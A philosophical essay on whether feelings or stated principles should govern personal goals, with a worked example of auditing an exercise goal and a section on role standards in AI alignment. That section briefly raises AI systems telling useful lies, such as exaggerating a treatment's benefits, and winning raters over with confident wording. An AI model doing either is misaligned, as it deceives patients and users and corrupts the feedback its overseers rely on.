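If Ana's sister does fall ill and Ana feels that two evenings a week are no longer enough, most people would tell her to change her rule. But she might also feel, on a wet Thursday in an ordinary month, that two evenings are too many, and then most people would tell her to stick to it. Her feelings conflict with her rule both times, so she can't tell from the conflict alone whether to change the rule.

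### Feelings against principles

Harry Frankfurt's addict, who craves a drug but wants to stay clean, is the standard case for siding with the stated goal. In 1971, Frankfurt called the addict's wish to act on one of these desires and not the other a "second-order volition". He contrasts the addict with a "wanton", who, according to notes from Pomona College, can have conflicting desires without any preference about which of them wins. The unwilling addict wants his desire to stay clean to win, so it makes sense for him to describe his craving as "a force other than his own".

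In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson asked why a second-order volition should have this authority, since a person could question that wish too. Frankfurt's answer was that people can commit decisively to one of their desires. Watson thought stopping there was arbitrary. Peeters writes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his account of commitment had been "terribly obscure".

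Watson's question matters in practice. A girl whose family taught her that ambition is unfeminine may long to study engineering and wish she didn't have that longing. Her wish is second-order, like the addict's, but many people would favor her longing to study engineering over her wish to be rid of it.

Disgust can also conflict with a person's principles. Suppose a father believes that his son's marriage to another man is as good as any other marriage, but he feels disgust when the couple kisses. If his felt evaluation determined what he valued, he would have to conclude that he didn't really approve of the marriage. He is more likely to say that he does approve and hopes the disgust will fade. He can defend his principle to other people and apply it equally to his daughter's marriage, which he can't do with the disgust.

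The case for trusting feelings is stronger when the principle is bad. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is a kind of theft, and he sets out to report him. When he gets the chance, he can't do it, because he feels sympathy for Jim, and that sympathy is a better guide than his principle.

Feelings can also draw on more experience than anyone could put into a rule. *Goodhart's Imperius*, an essay based on a workshop class from around 2017, imagines a doctor who has investigated a thousand explanations for puzzling illnesses, of which about 100 proved right, 800 led nowhere and 100 are still unresolved. The doctor couldn't list everything the successful ones had in common, but a new explanation immediately seems promising or hopeless. Such a reaction deserves trust because it has had plenty of feedback. The father's disgust has had none, because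 it didn't develop from seeing such marriages turn out badly.

### Revising in both directions

Many philosophers think both feelings and principles can be revised. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of logic by changing any rule that permits an inference they can't accept, and rejecting any inference that breaks a rule they won't give up. John Rawls applied this idea to ethics in 1971 and called the result reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

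Rawls starts with "considered judgments", which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. They then look for principles that fit those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they can revise either, in light of the arguments and whatever else they know. Rawls treats even firm convictions, such as that racial discrimination is wrong, as "provisional fixed points" that people could still revise.

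Rawls would also leave out judgments that people make hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgment before reflection starts. The encyclopedia describes someone with far-right views who also feels some attraction to equality. If he discarded that feeling because he wasn't sure of it, he would lose the judgment most likely to change his mind.

The method can support Huck's sympathy without supporting the father's disgust. Huck has spent weeks with Jim, and little supports Huck's principle except that everyone he knows believes it. The father's principle fits his other views about love and fairness. He also knows that surgery and hair in his soup disgust him, though he doesn't think either is wrong.

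Peter Singer uses a similar argument against some moral intuitions. People generally think it is worse to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Singer suggests that this is because people evolved to react to violence at close quarters, and that this reaction has no moral weight. But parents' love for their children evolved too, so an evolutionary origin doesn't by itself discredit a feeling. A better reason for the father to discount his disgust is that it responds to things he considers irrelevant.

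Reflective equilibrium doesn't always produce one answer. Rawls accepted that a person might end up with different principles depending on how the reflection went. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral problems affected even professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. People who know about such biases can try to correct for them, but they may correct too much or too little.

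Some critics call the method empty because it can accommodate any objection. T. M. Scanlon replies that it rules out deciding in advance that one class of judgments is already justified or should be ignored. If he is right, it also rules out the claim that a person's internal evaluation automatically has authority over their stated goals.

A defender of the single-function claim could answer that internal evaluation still determines a person's goals, because principles have no influence until she finds them convincing. But "internal evaluation" would then mean the conclusion she reaches after reflection, and her initial reaction would only be evidence.

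### An audit of a goal

Someone could check an everyday goal in a similar way, using the following steps:

1. Ask what the goal is for, and write down the answer before going any further.
2. Imagine meeting the goal while its purpose fails.
3. Imagine achieving the purpose without the goal.
4. Look for real cases in which the measure and the purpose diverged.
5. Compare reactions to the goal and its alternatives on different days and under different descriptions.
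6. Keep, narrow, replace or drop the goal.

Writing down the purpose makes it harder to invent a new one later to justify keeping the goal. The second step is an imaginary version of the outcome devaluation experiments with rats.

Suppose Ana's knee heals, and she wonders whether to go back to 10,000 steps a day. She first writes that the steps are for her health. That is too vague to test, so she writes instead that she wants to be able to climb hills with her sister when they are both seventy.

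She then imagines walking 10,000 steps every day for a year while hills get harder for her to climb. The thought gives her no satisfaction, which suggests that the count is still only a proxy for her. Tom would probably feel some pride if he imagined the same thing about his streak. He would need to ask whether the streak was worth the damage to his knee, rather than whether it accurately measures something else.

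Next, Ana imagines that swimming has kept her fit and that she hardly walks. She is mostly pleased, but she is surprised to feel a slight sense of loss. She realizes that her evening walk is her only time away from screens, so she adds that to her list of purposes.

For the fourth step, she looks up some days in her tracker and diary:

| | Steps | Minutes out of breath | Knee pain next day (0–10) |
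|---|---|---|---|
| Hill walk | 14,000 | 90 | 4 |
| Shopping trip | 11,400 | 0 | 3 |
| Swim | 3,100 | 40 | 0 |
| Day at her desk | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |

The count correctly ranks the hill walk first for exercise and the day at her desk last. But it ranks the shopping trip far above the swim, even though the swim did more for her fitness and didn't hurt her knee.

Finally, she compares the step target with three swims a week by rating each from 0 to 10. She does this once when rested and once when tired. Each time, she rates the goals as stated, then rates a description of an ordinary day spent pursuing each one, including the rain and the bus to the pool.

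| | 10,000 steps | Three swims |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, bare goal | 8 | 7 |
| Tired, bare goal | 4 | 5 |
| Rested, ordinary day | 5 | 7 |
| Tired, ordinary day | 2 | 4 |

She rates the step target above swimming only when she is rested and thinking of it as a number. When she pictures an ordinary day, she rates swimming two points higher, whether she is tired or not. Tiredness lowers every rating, so she would have learned very little if she had rated the steps when rested and the swims when tired.

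She decides to replace the count with three swims a week and to keep her evening walk but leave the tracker at home. She could have kept the count if it had matched her purposes, limited it to weeks when she couldn't swim, or dropped it without replacing it if she had lost interest in both hills and fresh air. Three swims a week is also a proxy, so she plans to check it in six months.

### How the audit can go wrong

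A measure can train the reactions someone uses to check it. In *Goodhart's Imperius*, a man who wants to lose weight steps on his bathroom scale every day. High numbers upset him, and after a while even glancing towards the scale feels slightly unpleasant. He learns not to look. Although he still wants to lose weight, he eventually stops noticing the scale and so misses the evidence that he isn't losing any.

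The essay describes its own account as partly speculative. One commenter calls the account too pessimistic, because people function fairly well and most of their proxies may be fine. Another commenter, who was often late, gives an example similar to the one about the scale. He once caught himself cursing at his watch before he had read the time, and then found that he wasn't late.

Ana's tracker could have had the opposite effect. If it buzzed whenever she reached 10,000 steps, she might feel a small thrill at the number even while imagining a useless year of walking. To find out whether the buzz was causing the thrill, she could put the tracker in a drawer for a month and then repeat the second and third steps. If the thrill had gone, the buzz was probably the cause, although her interest in walking might also have faded.

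Other people can shape a person's reactions for much longer than a tracker can. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people's preferences adapt to the options they have. A woman whose family never let her study may feel no wish to study, no matter when she considers it or how it is described. Her reactions would easily pass the fifth step because they are consistent, but consistency shows only that whatever produced them is still there. She would learn more by spending time with women who had studied, or by asking who benefited from her not wanting to study.

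Rawls's conditions for considered judgments help people set aside judgments made when tired or panicked, but nobody can meet all of the conditions when judging their own goals. Ana, for example, can't meet the condition of having nothing to gain or lose when she makes a decision about her exercise. She can at least avoid deciding at nine in the evening, when dropping the goal would get her out of that night's swim.

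Even a well-rested person can revise her goals too often. Suppose that swimming is good for Ana, but before each swim there is a 30% chance that she will feel like giving up. If she quit the first time she felt that way, she would have only a 1.4% chance of completing a month of twelve swims (0.7¹² ≈ 0.014). If she instead reviewed the goal once a month, and quit only if she had felt like giving up before at least eight of the twelve swims, she would have about a 1% chance of quitting by mistake. If swimming became so bad for her that she had an 80% chance of feeling like giving up before each swim, she would have about a 93% chance of quitting at the end of the month under the same rule.

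These figures are reliable only if her feelings about each swim are independent, but bad moods often last for weeks, so a month of grief could make her give up swimming when she would soon enjoy it again. She also shouldn't wait for the review to act on some feelings. A sharp pain in her knee, unlike reluctance to get into cold water, is direct evidence that pursuing the goal is damaging what it was meant to protect. And if she has promised to swim with a friend who is afraid to go alone, she has a reason to turn up even when she doesn't feel like it.

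### Standards for roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI systems should also meet standards that don't come from one person's preferences. They model a human decision in three stages. First, the person assesses the options separately against each of her values. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, she works out what someone wants to do and whether the action would contribute to it. She then weighs these assessments against each other as far as she can in that situation, and finally acts on the result.

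The second stage may leave some options unranked. In the paper's example, someone can either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A program that scored both options would hide the difficulty of comparing them.

They accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. But an assistant that helps someone for years will have to deal with changes in her preferences. If she changes her mind because she has learned something, it can aim for what she would want if she were well informed. If she takes up a new way of life, her old and new preferences may be equally well informed, so something else has to determine which of them the assistant should serve.

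They answer that an assistant should meet the standard appropriate to its role. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what someone wants and helps her understand a hard choice without pretending to know the best option. It pays attention to the values behind her requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. Ana's physiotherapist follows similar standards. She asks what Ana wants to be able to do, warns her about long walks and lets her decide. She can do this without knowing Ana's whole value function or whether Ana has one.

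Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that companies already train chatbots on such standards, although the companies describe the training as learning human preferences. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, and that may not be the answer they would enjoy more.

*Against Coercion* (2026) disagrees, arguing that this training doesn't use any principled criteria, because the raters usually aren't experts in ethics and the chatbot can win their approval with confident wording or neat formatting. Both descriptions could be partly right. A company may ask its raters to judge truthfulness, but they may favor whatever sounds true.

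Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, instead of setting them by adding up people's preferences. If most users would enjoy a program that produced copyrighted stories, adding up preferences would favour the program, but a negotiated agreement might give the copyright holders a veto.

A machine can't simulate a negotiation before every decision, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes using fewer resources to approximate what the parties would agree to. It calls these approximations "proxy-alignment targets". This is more practical, but proxies for an agreement can fail in the same ways as other proxies.

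Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that parties with bad values might negotiate bad standards. Where bribery is normal, for example, they might agree that an assistant should help arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI systems to be as competent as possible within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They make honesty a limit because a machine that maximized good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it.

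They justify these limits partly as what people want from AI on reflection, even if people reward flattery in the moment. So they still rely on human judgment, but they favor the standards people endorse over people's immediate reactions. They also concede that the limits can't be enforced absolutely, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests holding an AI system to the standards of its role, such as the professional ethics of teaching for a tutor, or fairness and impartiality for a mediator. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that social norms can encode exclusion or domination, so finding out what people expect of a role doesn't settle whether a machine should comply. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticizes existing methods for assuming that human preferences form a single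 objective whose authority never changes. A role's standards could also become outdated, so people would need to revise them, much as Ana plans to review her swimming.

None of this shows that people lack a single value function. A physiotherapist should warn Ana about her knee whether Ana has one value function or several. But role standards make it less plausible that a person's own evaluation is the only authority over her goals. If Ana asks what a good sister would do, her mood that day is at most part of the answer.

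### Using the audit without a single function

Ana could follow most of the steps, such as naming a purpose, imagining it failing and looking up what happened on particular days, without assuming that all her purposes serve one underlying value. If she has several values, she will name several purposes in the first step, as she did when she added time away from screens. She then has to check each purpose separately, because a replacement that serves one might fail another.

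The fifth step also works on any of these views, but what the ratings mean depends on the view. In Ana's table, the step target averages 4.75 and the swims average 5.75. If she has a stable value for each option, these averages estimate it, once she has corrected for known biases. If she constructs her preferences, there is no stable value to estimate, but she can still see from the table that the step target appeals to her mainly as a number, and she can decide that a description of an ordinary day is a fairer basis for her choice.

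A single value function would make the most difference at the last step, because a large enough gain in fitness could then always make up for losing her evening walk. If she had several values and no set rate for trading one against another, she could only keep both activities, as she did, or choose one and accept the loss of the other.

The two views also disagree about when to stop asking what a goal is for. If every goal Ana can state is a proxy, climbing hills with her sister at seventy must stand for something else. She could imagine substitutes, such as climbing with a friendly stranger, just as the sailor's wife could imagine substitutes for the sea. If none appealed to her nearly as much, a defender of the single-function claim would still expect some further value to turn up eventually. Until it did, Ana would have nothing else to check the goal against.
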